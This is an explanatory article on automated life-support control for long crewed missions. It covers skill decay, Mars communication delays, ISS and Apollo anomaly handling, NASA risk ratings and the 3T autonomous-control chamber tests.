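# Automated Life Support on Long Space Missions and the Loss of Crew Competence

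## Life support, its control, and what crew competence means

A life-support system is the equipment that keeps air, pressure, temperature, water and food within the limits people need to survive. On a short flight it can run on supplies brought from Earth, such as tanks of oxygen and water, packed meals, and canisters of a chemical that absorbs exhaled carbon dioxide. A journey to Mars and back takes two to three years, which is too long to carry everything, so mission planners intend to recycle air and water on board and perhaps grow some of the food. The machinery for this is intricate and needs continual adjustment, and a small crew has other work to do, so much of it will have to run automatically.

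Engineers in other industries learned decades ago that people who seldom run an automated process tend to lose the ability to run it, which psychologists call skill decay. They need that ability most when the automatic equipment has failed. A crew orbiting Earth can rely on ground support, the controllers and engineers who monitor the spacecraft and guide its crew by radio. A crew near Mars could wait most of an hour for an answer. It is uncertain whether that crew could notice, understand and repair a failure by itself. Human intervention also might not always help, since people sometimes make matters worse.

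### What the equipment does

The European standards body ECSS (2008) describes life support as controlling the cabin environment, providing resources and managing waste. According to *Bioregenerative Life Support for Sustainability in Space* (Wheeler, 2022), one person's daily needs are about 0.83 kg of oxygen, 0.62 kg of food, 3.56 kg of water for drinking and preparing food, and another 26 kg of water for washing, laundry and the toilet. Each day, that person produces 1 kg of carbon dioxide, a little solid waste and nearly 30 kg of water, some of it as vapour in the cabin air. Water makes up about 95 per cent of the incoming mass, which is why recycling it saves so much mass.

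Carbon dioxide removal illustrates the trade-offs of moving from stored supplies to recycling. NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), a technical brief for spacecraft designers, describes both methods. A canister of lithium hydroxide reacts with the gas to form a solid and water. It is simple and highly reliable but can be used only once. The main American scrubber on the International Space Station instead passes dried air through a bed of zeolite, a porous mineral that traps carbon dioxide, while a second bed, shut off from the cabin, heats up and releases its trapped gas into space. When the working bed fills, valves swap the two. The scrubber consumes little except electricity, but it takes up room, needs spare parts and maintenance, and can shed dust that damages seals. It also adds valves, heaters and a timed cycle, all of which can go wrong.

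Regenerative life support recycles air and water instead of using up stored supplies. In bioregenerative life support, plants or microbes do part of the recycling and also produce food.

### From a thermostat to fault management

The control of all this comes in layers, which Jones (2019), in *Controls and Automation Research in Space Life Support*, sets out in a review of some fifty years of NASA work. At the bottom is a single feedback loop. A thermostat measures temperature and turns a heater on when the reading falls below a chosen value, the set point. Processes that need smoother handling use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which calculates its correction from the error e, the gap between the set point and the reading:

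correction = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of e over time) + Kd × (rate of change of e)

The proportional term responds to the current gap. The integral term builds up while a small gap persists and eventually removes it. The derivative term responds to how fast the gap is changing and can damp an overshoot. Engineers tune the weights of the three terms, and a badly tuned controller makes the process oscillate around its target. Each regenerative machine typically has a dedicated controller that combines such loops with fixed sequences, such as the scrubber's switch between beds.

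A network can then bring the readings together on one display, where people watch the whole system and adjust it by hand. Under supervisory control, a central computer sets the targets for the separate controllers in each piece of equipment. By NASA's figures, a person exercising hard gives off roughly seven times as much carbon dioxide as during ordinary activity, so a central computer with access to the day's timetable could speed up the scrubber before crew members exercise. According to Jones, supervisory control suits small, rapid adjustments, while people still plan large changes of configuration.

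Fault management, the layer above routine control, means detecting a fault, finding its cause and restoring the function. Software, people or both may do it. One common software method runs a model of the equipment alongside the equipment and compares predicted readings with real ones. A growing difference signals a fault, and another program matches the pattern of differences to a likely cause. Unlike a catalogue of past failures, this method can cover failures that arise from a design change or a new environment, but it depends on the model being right.

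It is not obvious how much of this a spacecraft needs. A General Dynamics design of 1966 already combined automatic control with people who would start, shut down, monitor, maintain and override the system. Yet Jones found in 2019 that working life support systems hardly used the upper layers of control. He and a colleague had argued in 2003 that simple, low-level control was adequate and that extra sophistication added complexity without any clear gain in reliability. The air in a cabin is a large buffer, so control can be slow to respond. The case for more automation grows stronger as designers shrink the buffers and couple the recycling loops more tightly.

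Engineers often describe such choices with a scale of levels of automation (or autonomy). Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) note in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* that these scales differ in detail but all use whole numbers to run from full human control to full machine control, and that most developers consider only the levels in between feasible. For life support, a single number hides differences between tasks, because the same equipment may regulate temperature without human help and leave all diagnosis to people.

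### Four abilities, and the switch that replaces none of them

An anomaly is behaviour that departs from what people expected and needs explaining. When one occurs, a person or an automated system has to detect it, diagnose it, decide what to do and carry out the work in time. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, treat these as separate steps, each with its own needs in data, tools and expertise. Practical competence is the ability to complete all these steps before the crew comes to harm. It draws on at least four abilities that have little in common.

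Running equipment by hand is a control skill. The operator holds a temperature or flow steady without making it swing, which takes a sense of how quickly the process responds.

Diagnosis is reasoning from symptoms to causes, which involves thinking of possible causes and devising tests to tell them apart. A high carbon dioxide reading might come from a full sorbent bed, a stuck valve, a weak fan or a bad sensor. If a crew member has a headache but the reading is normal, they might be breathing a pocket of stale air that no fixed sensor samples.

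Repairs require tools, spares and hands-on practice. They also become more intricate far from Earth because, as Buckland and colleagues point out, a crew with few spares must mend the broken component, whereas a crew in Earth orbit could replace the entire unit.

Judging living plants differs from the other three because no set point defines a healthy plant. Drooping leaves may mean too little water, or so much that the roots lack air. Weightlessness also changes how water and oxygen reach the roots, in ways researchers have yet to work out. The grower needs to have seen many plants, healthy and sick, under comparable conditions.

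Practicing one of these skills does not necessarily maintain another. On the International Space Station, for example, astronauts make repairs while specialists on Earth do most of the diagnosing. In *Characterizing Self-Sufficiency and Habitability for Autonomous Deep-Space Habitat Operations*, Zaccarine (2024) makes a related distinction between monitoring, maintenance and fault management, and says a habitat must be able to do all three without help from Earth.

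A manual override is the technical means for a person to replace an automatic command with their own, and a crew can have one without the competence to use it. The clearest example from aviation is Air France flight 447. In 2009 its automatic flight system detected faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic and handed control to the pilots. They had the controls and full authority to use them, but the aircraft stalled and crashed. Investigators listed the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes. Veitch and colleagues cite the crash as a case of skill degradation through automation, but the investigators described a slightly different problem, a skill that the pilots had no chance to acquire. Refresher training does not help someone who never received the initial training.

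The same problem could arise in a spacecraft. If the scrubber's automatic sequence stopped, an astronaut could command the valves by hand. But if she did not know which bed was full, she might send cabin air through it, and the carbon dioxide would keep rising even though the override worked.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation erodes competence, and it concerns process plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers who see human operators as slow and unreliable automate every task that can be reduced to rules. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and they also have to monitor the automatic equipment and take over when it fails.

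Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced operators, she noted, bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it oscillate around the target. The skill deteriorates without use, particularly fine control over the timing and strength of responses, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a beginner again. Such a person cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Taking over also calls for more skill than ordinary operation, because something has broken and the process needs unusual handling.

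Knowledge fades along with manual skill. People readily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works better by acting on it and seeing the results than in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned on manual ones, and that later operators would lack this experience. Astronauts who have only used automated life support would be in the same position as those later operators from the day of launch. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, they would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

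Studies of vigilance have found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Nor can a person check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer was installed because it decides faster and weighs more variables. Good control can even hide a developing fault. For example, if a scrubber slowly loses capacity while its controller runs the fan faster to compensate, the cabin reading stays normal until the fan can go no faster.

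She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training for those has to teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training, because the work itself gives operators so little practice.

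Bainbridge supported her argument with studies, mostly from control rooms and cockpits, but reported no experiment of her own. She did not say how quickly any particular skill fades, which only retention tests can establish. Some of the evidence she cited also favours automation. In one study, pilots with an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal but planned more during aircraft emergencies, apparently because the autopilot left them free to think. She conceded, too, that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) also emphasises human strengths, treating human variability as an asset without which training, procedures and automation would seldom work. That is a reason to keep people involved, but it does not show how well they adapt after months of having little to do.

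### Why Earth cannot talk a Mars crew through a repair

Distance limits how much a crew can rely on experts on Earth instead of its own expertise. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated the light-speed delay along four possible routes with departure in 2039. The one-way delay peaks at about 22 minutes and is mostly between 15 and 20 minutes while the crew is at Mars. A question and its answer can therefore spend about 44 minutes in transit, in addition to the time people on Earth need to work out the answer.

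Every route also included one longer interruption. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disturbs radio signals that pass close to it. If communication fails whenever Mars appears within two degrees of the Sun, the interruption lasts about 13 days for a crew on a long stay at Mars and about 20 days for a crew on its way home from a short one. The two-degree limit is an assumption that depends on the radio band. A relay spacecraft well to one side of the Sun could carry messages around it, but would add roughly five minutes each way to the ordinary delay.

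Live guidance depends on quick exchanges because diagnosis proceeds by guess and test, with each result suggesting the next test. Ten exchanges at 44 minutes each add up to more than seven hours of waiting. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* that even delays of seconds to a minute hamper controllers trying to catch fast-moving problems, and that Mars-scale delays shift time-critical decisions to the crew.

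Direct evidence about that last situation is thin. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2024) reviewed the experiments in *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* and found four papers on problem-solving under a Mars-like delay. All four used a delay of five minutes each way, which is below the maximum. Delay may also have a benefit. In a laboratory study summarised by Karasinski (2025), teams took significantly longer to repair failures under delay, but instant communication may have made wrong repairs more likely.

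Buckland and colleagues put the space station's average at 1.7 significant anomalies a year that needed urgent diagnosis by mission control, and at three or four a year while the station was new. At the lower rate, a crew on a three-year voyage would face about five, which would give them little practice.

### How long a crew has

How much these delays matter depends on the time margin, which is the time between a failure and when it begins to harm the crew. For example, carbon dioxide removal might stop in a sealed 100-cubic-metre cabin at 22 °C with four people inside. NASA's brief gives a carbon dioxide output of 1.04 kg per person on a day with exercise and 0.91 kg on a day without, so 1 kg per person per day is a reasonable approximation.

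The quantity that matters to the body is partial pressure, the part of the total air pressure that one gas contributes. The ideal gas law gives it as p = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas in moles, R is the gas constant (8.314), T is the temperature in kelvin and V is the volume. A mole of carbon dioxide weighs 0.044 kg, so 4 kg is about 91 moles, and the daily rise is

91 × 8.314 × 295 / 100 ≈ 2,230 pascals ≈ 17 mmHg

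or about 0.7 mmHg an hour. (Ordinary air pressure at sea level is 760 mmHg.)

NASA's standard limits the one-hour average for carbon dioxide to 3 mmHg. The example cabin would reach that level in a little over four hours if it began with no carbon dioxide, and in under an hour and a half if it began at 2 mmHg. The limit is mainly meant to keep headaches rare and is far below the level that threatens survival. Crews have reported nausea and poor sleep above 4.5 mmHg, which the cabin that began with none would reach in six to seven hours. In 1970, after an explosion crippled Apollo 13, the level in its lunar module rose to 14.9 mmHg, which the same cabin would reach in about 21 hours. The astronauts were still able to build an adapter from plastic bags, duct tape and a suit hose so that canisters from the command module would fit, and the level fell to 1 mmHg. Engineers on Earth had worked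 out the solution and explained it to them over a radio link with a delay of a few seconds.

The crew has longer before oxygen runs low, because the cabin air holds a reserve of it. Four people consume about 3.3 kg a day, which by the same calculation lowers the oxygen pressure by 19 mmHg, slightly more than carbon dioxide rises. Air at sea level contains oxygen at about 160 mmHg, or roughly 150 once the airways have moistened it. In its health standard for spaceflight, NASA finds no indication from life on Earth that long exposure to 127 mmHg, by the second measure, does harm. Oxygen in the example cabin would take about 30 hours to fall that far, while carbon dioxide would reach its own limit in four.

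How long a water reserve lasts depends on its size and on how the crew uses it. By Wheeler's figures, four people need about 14 kg a day for drinking and food, so a 100 kg reserve lasts a week. If they keep washing and doing laundry as usual, it lasts about 20 hours.

A crop failure unfolds even more slowly. Salad leaves take some weeks to grow from seed and grain takes months, so the crew lives on stored food until the next harvest, if it has enough. If the plants also clean the air, the gas calculation applies to them too, and the margin for air cleaning shrinks to hours unless a machine takes over.

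Given these numbers, how much the signal delay matters depends on the failure. Cabin carbon dioxide rises by 0.5 mmHg during one exchange with Earth, which a crew can tolerate. Over ten exchanges it rises by about 5 mmHg, more than the entire allowance, so the crew has to do most of the diagnosing or use stored canisters to gain time. A sick crop leaves time for many exchanges, except while the Sun blocks the signal. But the available time starts running when the failure begins, not when the crew discovers it, and Earth can advise on a root disease only after somebody on board has noticed that the plants look wrong.

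## The International Space Station: automatic equipment supervised from Earth

People have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, so it provides the longest record of who notices life-support failures in orbit and who fixes them. The air and water machines run automatically most of the time. When one malfunctions, staff in Houston usually diagnose the problem, and the astronauts continue their other work until something has to be done by hand.

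### One controller for each machine

Each of the station's regenerative machines has its own controller. No higher-level computer coordinates the scrubber, the oxygen generator and the water processor, for example by slowing one when another falls behind. NASA had wanted such a computer, and Jones describes what became of the plan.

In the late 1980s, NASA was designing Space Station Freedom, the forerunner of the present station. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the University of Alabama in Huntsville and Boeing together proposed automating its life support with four levels of control, from a controller in each equipment rack to one for the whole station. In between, a life-support manager would regulate the flow of carbon dioxide and water from one machine to the next. Model-based software would diagnose faults, at first on the ground and later on board. The engineers hoped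 the system would eventually be fully autonomous and need very little work from anyone in orbit or on Earth.

One of them conceded in 1990 that complete automation might not be feasible, because the underlying processes and the approach to control would also have to change. In 1991 NASA scaled back Freedom, and the designers of the International Space Station based its life support on Freedom's machines. They found supervisory control infeasible for the first version and expected to add it in an upgrade.

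By 2019 nobody had done this. The machines had so many problems after they reached orbit in the 2000s that NASA concentrated on making each one more reliable and easier to maintain. The detailed specification of 2004 required automatic fault management for the water recovery system, but NASA deleted the requirement in 2006 because it was too difficult to implement.

Jones thinks the main obstacle was a shortage of machines to learn from. Car makers automated steering and braking over decades of competing redesigns, with about a billion vehicles on the road. NASA has had only one working regenerative system, which is hard to reach, and has never had the money to build a series of new versions. He also ranks reliability well above advanced control for now, which makes sense, since coordinating machines brings little benefit while they keep breaking down. He is unsure whether the decades of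 research were worth their cost, although some of the software was useful in NASA's test chambers on Earth. UTC Aerospace Systems was still pursuing the idea in 2018, when it was designing a four-level control system for a deep-space version of the station's equipment, with software to estimate the likely cause of a fault.

The station is therefore less automated than the plants Bainbridge described. Jones notes that even normal operation takes considerable human effort. This work keeps people in practice, but most of them are on the ground.

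### Where the expertise is

Buckland and colleagues count more than 80 experts at consoles on Earth every day, with over 600 years of combined experience on particular systems. Some are flight controllers, who operate the station around the clock. Others are support engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, who know the hardware's design and history. Valinia, Allen and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)*, a study for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, that these teams spend hundreds of person-hours a day on monitoring and troubleshooting. The station has more than 300,000 sensors. It can send about 30,000 readings to the ground every ten seconds, and controllers fetch others from the onboard computers when they need them.

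Astronauts typically do not see the data controllers watch, and NASA does not expect them to monitor it. Controllers sometimes test an idea about a fault by sending commands to the equipment without the crew's knowledge. When an astronaut has to make a repair by hand, controllers supervise it live and often read out the steps. The astronaut may have to stop partway while engineers consult their fault trees and debate what to do next. *Extreme Problem Solving*, by McTigue, Parisi and colleagues, adds that training encourages crews to follow procedures from the ground exactly.

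Valinia and colleagues estimated, based on the astronauts eligible for flight in April 2021, that a four-person Mars crew would have about 91 years of relevant work experience, compared with about 660 for the ground team. A controller takes around two years to certify as an operator on a single system and longer to become a specialist, and then uses that knowledge constantly. An astronaut gets two years of basic training and about two more for a particular flight, spread over nearly twenty subjects that include life support, robotics, medicine and photography. Astronauts spend an average of 300 hours in simulators before launch, according to NASA's *Risk of Inadequate Systems Operations Support*. Valinia and colleagues warn that knowledge may fade significantly between training and flight, but they do not measure how much.

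Comparing 80 people with four exaggerates the gap for any single failure, because the 80 cover 22 specialities and only some of them would work on a broken scrubber. The two totals of years also measure different things, since years at one console are not the same as years in a varied career, but this difference puts the crew at a disadvantage. A training expert quoted by Buckland and colleagues points out that four people with 25 years' experience each, at four consoles, cannot replace ten people with ten years each at ten consoles. Both groups have 100 years of experience in total, but the smaller one lacks specialists for six of the ten jobs.

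None of this is skill decay, because mission control has done nearly all the problem-solving since the first American crewed flights in the 1960s, and NASA never relied on station crews to be able to diagnose a failing machine. We cannot learn from the station how quickly that ability fades. But crews have lived there among complicated machines for two decades without much of it, which shows that this is possible as long as someone who has the ability can talk to them without delay.

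Designers could at least show a Mars crew the readings, since they originate on board. Interpreting them would be harder. Engineers on Earth rely on drawings, test histories and records of past problems. Valinia and colleagues found this material scattered across poorly connected databases that the crew cannot open.

The support on Earth is not guaranteed to stay at its present size either. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), NASA's safety panel was worried about budget cuts that reduced the station's workforce, resupply flights and stocks of hardware.

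### From alarm to repair

In 2010 a high-voltage fault in its stack of cells shut down the oxygen generator, which splits water into oxygen and hydrogen. Teams on the ground immediately considered replacing the unit that held the stack with a spare on board. They also checked old water samples, found them more acidic than expected, and suggested treating the loop that circulates the water. Two days after the failure they decided to do both. The faulty unit later went back to Earth for engineers to examine. A crew on the way to Mars would have no laboratory for that work, and might fit the spare without learning why the original failed.

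NASA left the detailed timeline of that repair out of the public version of the study but released one for a cooling failure in December 2013. Engineers manage cooling as thermal control, separately from air and water, but a crew needs it just as much. Two external loops, A and B, carry heat away from the station in liquid ammonia. *NASA Engineering and Safety Center 2021 Study* (Vera, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs what happened when loop A became too cold.

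Software detected the problem and shut the loop down. This was sensible because water in the heat exchangers could have frozen and broken the barrier that keeps ammonia out of the cabin. But loop B could not cool all of the station's equipment, and much of it, including parts of the electrical power system, was in danger of overheating. Six alarms sounded in the first minute and more than thirty in the first half hour. Mission control told the astronauts that it was responding and that they should keep to their normal schedule.

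Controllers then had to work out which equipment to move to loop B and which to switch off, while also starting to restart the pump, which they had to finish within hours. The restart made the loop colder. The procedure called for a valve to move so that coolant would bypass the radiators, but the valve was about 30 degrees out of position and could not move far enough. No sensor measured the valve's position, so the software calculated it from the flow rate. Within 90 minutes of the first alarm, controllers were moving the valve through a range of settings to see how the loop responded.

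The astronauts helped to switch off some equipment at the end of their day and otherwise carried on as normal. Over the following week, controllers remotely tried heaters, other valves and turning the pump off and on. Nothing worked, so the ground team decided to replace the whole pump module, which required a spacewalk. The crew took on a large part of the work only after that decision. The ground teams worked in four shifts a day, and the whole effort took 14 days.

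The automatic shutdown worked, but the software could not solve the problem that remained, and following the written procedure was not enough either. Someone had to suspect that the valve was in the wrong position and then test that idea without making the problem worse.

Vera and colleagues also replayed the first hour as if it had happened on the way to Mars. The alarms would take 20 minutes to reach Earth. If controllers then spent 15 minutes on the problem and their reply took another 20, the crew would receive advice that was 55 minutes out of date. By then the crew would have had to start the pump procedure and protect the overheating equipment themselves, with alarms still going off. Delay would have done most harm in the first few hours. The later troubleshooting lasted a week, and controllers could have done much of the thinking from a distance, with the crew running the tests and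 sending back the results. Vera and colleagues expect crews to consult Earth on anything slow enough to allow it.

### Apollo 13

The Apollo 13 rescue followed the same division of labour. Within minutes of the explosion, controllers in Houston were working on the problem and sending the crew instructions. McTigue and colleagues ask what would have happened if the spacecraft had been on a seven-month journey, with news of the accident taking 20 minutes to reach mission control and every reply another 20. Apollo 13 could head home, but a Mars crew would have to keep a damaged ship working for months or years.

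Of all the parts of the rescue, the improvised carbon dioxide adapter, which engineers on Earth designed, would have been least affected by a communication delay. Carbon dioxide builds up slowly enough that the instructions would still have been useful if they had arrived 20 minutes late, whereas the guidance given in the first minutes after the explosion would have come too late to help.

The transcripts show how much astronauts of that era talked to the ground. When Apollo 14 had trouble docking, crew and controllers exchanged 154 messages in an hour and 44 minutes, or about three every two minutes. A crew near Mars would have to manage without this kind of conversation.

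### How NASA counted its anomalies

The figure of 1.7 urgent anomalies a year comes from a research programme on what a crew would need to handle failures alone. In *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations*, Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021) analysed malfunctions on the station and on Apollo, remotely observed NASA's troubleshooting teams at work, and interviewed astronauts, controllers and instructors. For the station, they used NASA's database of problems recorded as items for investigation, which contained 67 high-priority items from 2002 to 2019.

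Valinia and colleagues class 33 of those as incidents in the vehicle's own systems that required urgent diagnosis. They count an anomaly as urgent if it affects a critical system, uses up an essential resource or involves uncertainty. Uncertainty here means that no procedure covers the problem, someone has to find the cause, and harm may follow soon. The chart in Vera and colleagues covers 2000 to 2019, and 33 incidents over those twenty years average about 1.7 a year.

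Deciding which items are urgent takes judgement, and the total has changed. McTigue and colleagues, working from a 2020 interim report, found only 18 urgent incidents among the same 67 items, or one a year. Panontin and colleagues linked 35 of the 67 to malfunctions in vehicle systems. The later documents give 33. Under a stricter view of what needs urgent diagnosis, the rate could be little more than half the usual figure.

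The rate also fell steeply over time, which the average does not show. Valinia and colleagues estimate three or four incidents a year during the station's first six years, which they call its burn-in phase. That would account for 18 to 24 of the 33 incidents and leave 9 to 15 for the years after, or roughly one a year.

For Apollo, the researchers found 362 anomalies in the mission reports from 11 crewed flights. They counted 35 as significant and urgent, combining incidents that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had listed as significant with problems that experts judged to need urgent diagnosis. Buckland and colleagues found that 10 of the 11 missions had at least one significant anomaly in which the crew relied heavily on mission control. But the flights were unusual. None lasted much more than 12 days, so urgent incidents came about once every three days, compared with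 once every seven months on the station. Apollo crews were also launching, docking and landing in new vehicles, while a station mostly stays in orbit.

### Would a Mars craft fail as often?

These counts cover every system on board. The 35 malfunctions that Panontin and colleagues identified were spread over cooling, power, life support, guidance and structures, so the rate for air and water equipment alone must be lower. A crew would still have to deal with malfunctions in the other systems, and a power failure can stop a scrubber just as a stuck valve can.

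Valinia and colleagues expect the early, higher rate to apply, because a Mars mission of two or three years would fall entirely within the burn-in phase of its equipment. At three or four a year, a three-year voyage would bring 9 to 12 urgent anomalies, about twice as many as the long-run average suggests. They also put the chance of a serious problem of unknown origin during the journey to Mars at more than 50 per cent, and call this conservative. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If incidents occur at random at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in a time t is

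1 − e^(−rt)

For a seven-month journey, the chance of at least one urgent incident is 63 per cent at a rate of 1.7 a year and 87 per cent at 3.5. At McTigue and colleagues' lower count of one a year, it is 44 per cent, so the claim of "more than 50" depends on which incidents count as urgent.

A Mars craft might have fewer failures than the station because it would be smaller, with less equipment to go wrong. Its builders could also learn from the station's breakdowns and run the life-support machines near Earth for a year or two before anyone left, which would complete much of the burn-in. But each failure might be more dangerous, because a small craft has less room for spares and backup machines, and its smaller reserves of air and water would leave the crew less time to respond.

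The database also measures how often the present arrangement needs experts on the ground. Some incidents may have required them only because nobody on board had the data or the training. A crew with both might have handled a few of the 33 alone and found the rest as hard as the experts did.

Besides urgent anomalies, the station produces about 29 alarms a year that require immediate action, by the crew or the ground, to prevent injury, death or damage. On a Mars craft, the crew would have to handle most of these alarms.

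### The risk rating

NASA has concluded from all this that, without quick help from Earth, a crew may be unable to cope with a critical malfunction. It has called this the risk of inadequate human-systems integration architecture, meaning the whole arrangement of crew, ground experts, machines, data and radio links that keeps a spacecraft working. According to NASA's *Human System Risk Board*, the panel of specialists of that name assigns each risk a likelihood and a consequence for eight reference missions.

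Slides that Buckland and colleagues presented in July 2022 give the likelihood and consequence scores, each out of five. Likelihood is five for every mission, even a stay of under 30 days in Earth orbit. Consequence is two in orbit around the Earth or Moon, three for missions that land on the Moon, four for a preparatory Mars mission of less than a year, and five for a full Mars mission. Only the consequence score rises with distance, because the same kinds of failure would have worse results when help, spares and a way home are further off. The board accepts the risk in Earth orbit, where it knows that failures will happen and trusts people on the ground to deal with them. It rates the risk red, the highest category, for lunar landings and Mars missions.

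NASA has since renamed the risk. Its current page, *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, dates from September 2025 and describes the same danger. The page gives no score, so the ratings above are from 2022.

The rating is based on solid evidence that urgent failures happen and that ground experts have resolved them, but on much less evidence about what a crew could do alone, because no crew has had to try for long. Valinia and colleagues looked for comparable groups on Earth and found none. Nuclear submarines can stay out of contact, but they carry crews of 50 to 100 or more. Everest expeditions, which have little expertise available, do not last for years.

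Buckland and colleagues think a crew would need more reliable machines, better artificial intelligence, continued help from Earth despite the delay, and more training, because no one of these would be enough alone. Astronauts and controllers whom McTigue and colleagues interviewed wanted future crews to have a far deeper understanding of how the systems interact than training now provides, including what else will change when they close a valve or cut the power. Buckland and colleagues wrote in 2022 that artificial intelligence would not replace human creativity and problem-solving, but they did not compare a crew's diagnoses with a program's, and the software has improved a great deal since.

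## NASA's chamber tests of autonomous life-support control

While NASA was building the station without a supervisory computer, engineers at its Johnson Space Center in Houston were testing supervisory software on the ground. They had written the software, called 3T after its three tiers, for robots that ran for a few hours at a time. From 1995 they adapted it to life support, where it had to run for months. In 1997 it managed the gases for a sealed chamber in which four people lived for 91 days, and in 2001 and 2002 it ran a water-recovery system around the clock for 16 months.

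### How a command travels through 3T

*Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) describes the three layers. The bottom layer consists of skills, small programs that read sensors and drive pumps, valves and heaters in real time. In the water system, for example, this layer kept a tank half full by varying the speed of its feed pump. The middle layer, the sequencer, selects a procedure from its library to suit current conditions and works through the steps. The top layer, the planner, schedules tasks according to the goals and the resources available. In the chamber test, it scheduled planting, harvesting and the burning of waste.

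One of the water system's machines used reverse osmosis, which forces water at high pressure through membranes that hold back dissolved salts. The water left behind turned into brine, and at the end of each cycle, about every four and a half hours, the machine had to purge the brine into an evaporator. In 3T's design the planner would order such a task, though in this test engineers mostly did the planner's job. The sequencer then looked up the purge procedure, which had five steps:

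1. Start the feed pump.
2. Stop the recirculation pump.
3. Turn the outlet valve to a reject line, to relieve the pressure downstream.
4. Turn the process valve to "purge".
5. Turn the outlet valve to the tank.

At each valve step, the sequencer checked whether the valve was already in the right position. If not, it activated a skill that set one of the valve's control lines high and the others low. The valve took three or four seconds to turn. Another skill monitored the lines that reported the valve's position. When the line for the correct position went high, this skill signalled the sequencer, which then moved on to the next step.

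If no signal came within a time limit, the step counted as failed. The sequencer could then try another method. If it had none left, it could put the equipment into a safe state, and the planner could make a new plan that allowed for the loss. The designers call this "cognizant failure", meaning that each layer detects when it has not reached its intended state and reports this to the layer above. In *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues (2005) credit it with much of 3T's ability to run without people.

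Autonomous control only works if a sensor reports what the hardware has actually done. The station's misplaced coolant valve in 2013 had no such sensor. The water team faced the same problem on a smaller scale when its manager chose cheap pumps that did not report their speed. The software had to infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump had responded to a command, which took three to five minutes. The team accepted the delay because pressure built up slowly.

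### Four people, a wheat crop and an incinerator

In the 1997 test, wheat in a separate chamber turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of the four crew members. Physical and chemical equipment recycled the air for the other three. For part of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days, using oxygen and producing carbon dioxide for the wheat. For 73 of the test's 91 days, 3T moved the two gases between the crew chamber, the plant chamber, an airlock and storage tanks.

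Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, report how much labour 3T saved. In earlier tests, engineers watched and adjusted the controls in two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. With 3T, gas transfer took six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. With one incineration every four days, that comes to about 19 hours a week, a sixth of the earlier figure.

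The engineers who saved this time worked outside the chamber. They stayed in the control room around the clock because other equipment in the test was not automated, so nobody had to trust 3T alone. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues cite a report that the four crew members spent roughly 1.5 hours a day on maintenance and repair, with engineers always available to help. They add that a Mars base would have many more systems to maintain.

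Engineers still did many tasks by hand. They calibrated sensors, because it was hard to automate deciding when a sensor needed it, and they started the incinerator's software before each burn. The software also prompted them for laboratory results that the equipment's sensors could not supply. When nutrients leached away and some of the wheat died, people planted extra crops and adjusted the nutrient balance. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that biological equipment was more sensitive to its surroundings than physical and chemical machines, and more likely to behave unexpectedly.

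### Sixteen months of recycled water

The water test had no crew. Volunteers supplied urine and water from showers and hand-washing. This wastewater passed through four machines in turn. Microbes removed organic compounds and ammonia, reverse osmosis removed salts, an evaporator recovered more water from the brine, and a final stage purified the water to drinking standard. 3T handled more than 200 sensors and actuators (the pumps, valves and other devices that carry out commands).

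Bonasso and colleagues report that the software ran unattended for 98.75 per cent of the test period, or 6,684 of 6,768 hours. The 6,768 hours equal 282 days, which is well short of 16 months but about the time between a restart in March 2001 and the end of the main test on 25 December. The percentage describes only the software. The water system itself did worse. Hardware failures halted it about 25 times, and the building lost power five or six times.

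"Unattended" meant that nobody sat at the controls. An engineer on duty still checked the readings every six hours, including at weekends, usually remotely, and went to the laboratory when something needed fixing. This was a large change from three shifts a day, and the managers needed some persuading. They still wanted someone in the laboratory overnight for the first two weeks of January 2001, and agreed to full autonomy only at the end of that month.

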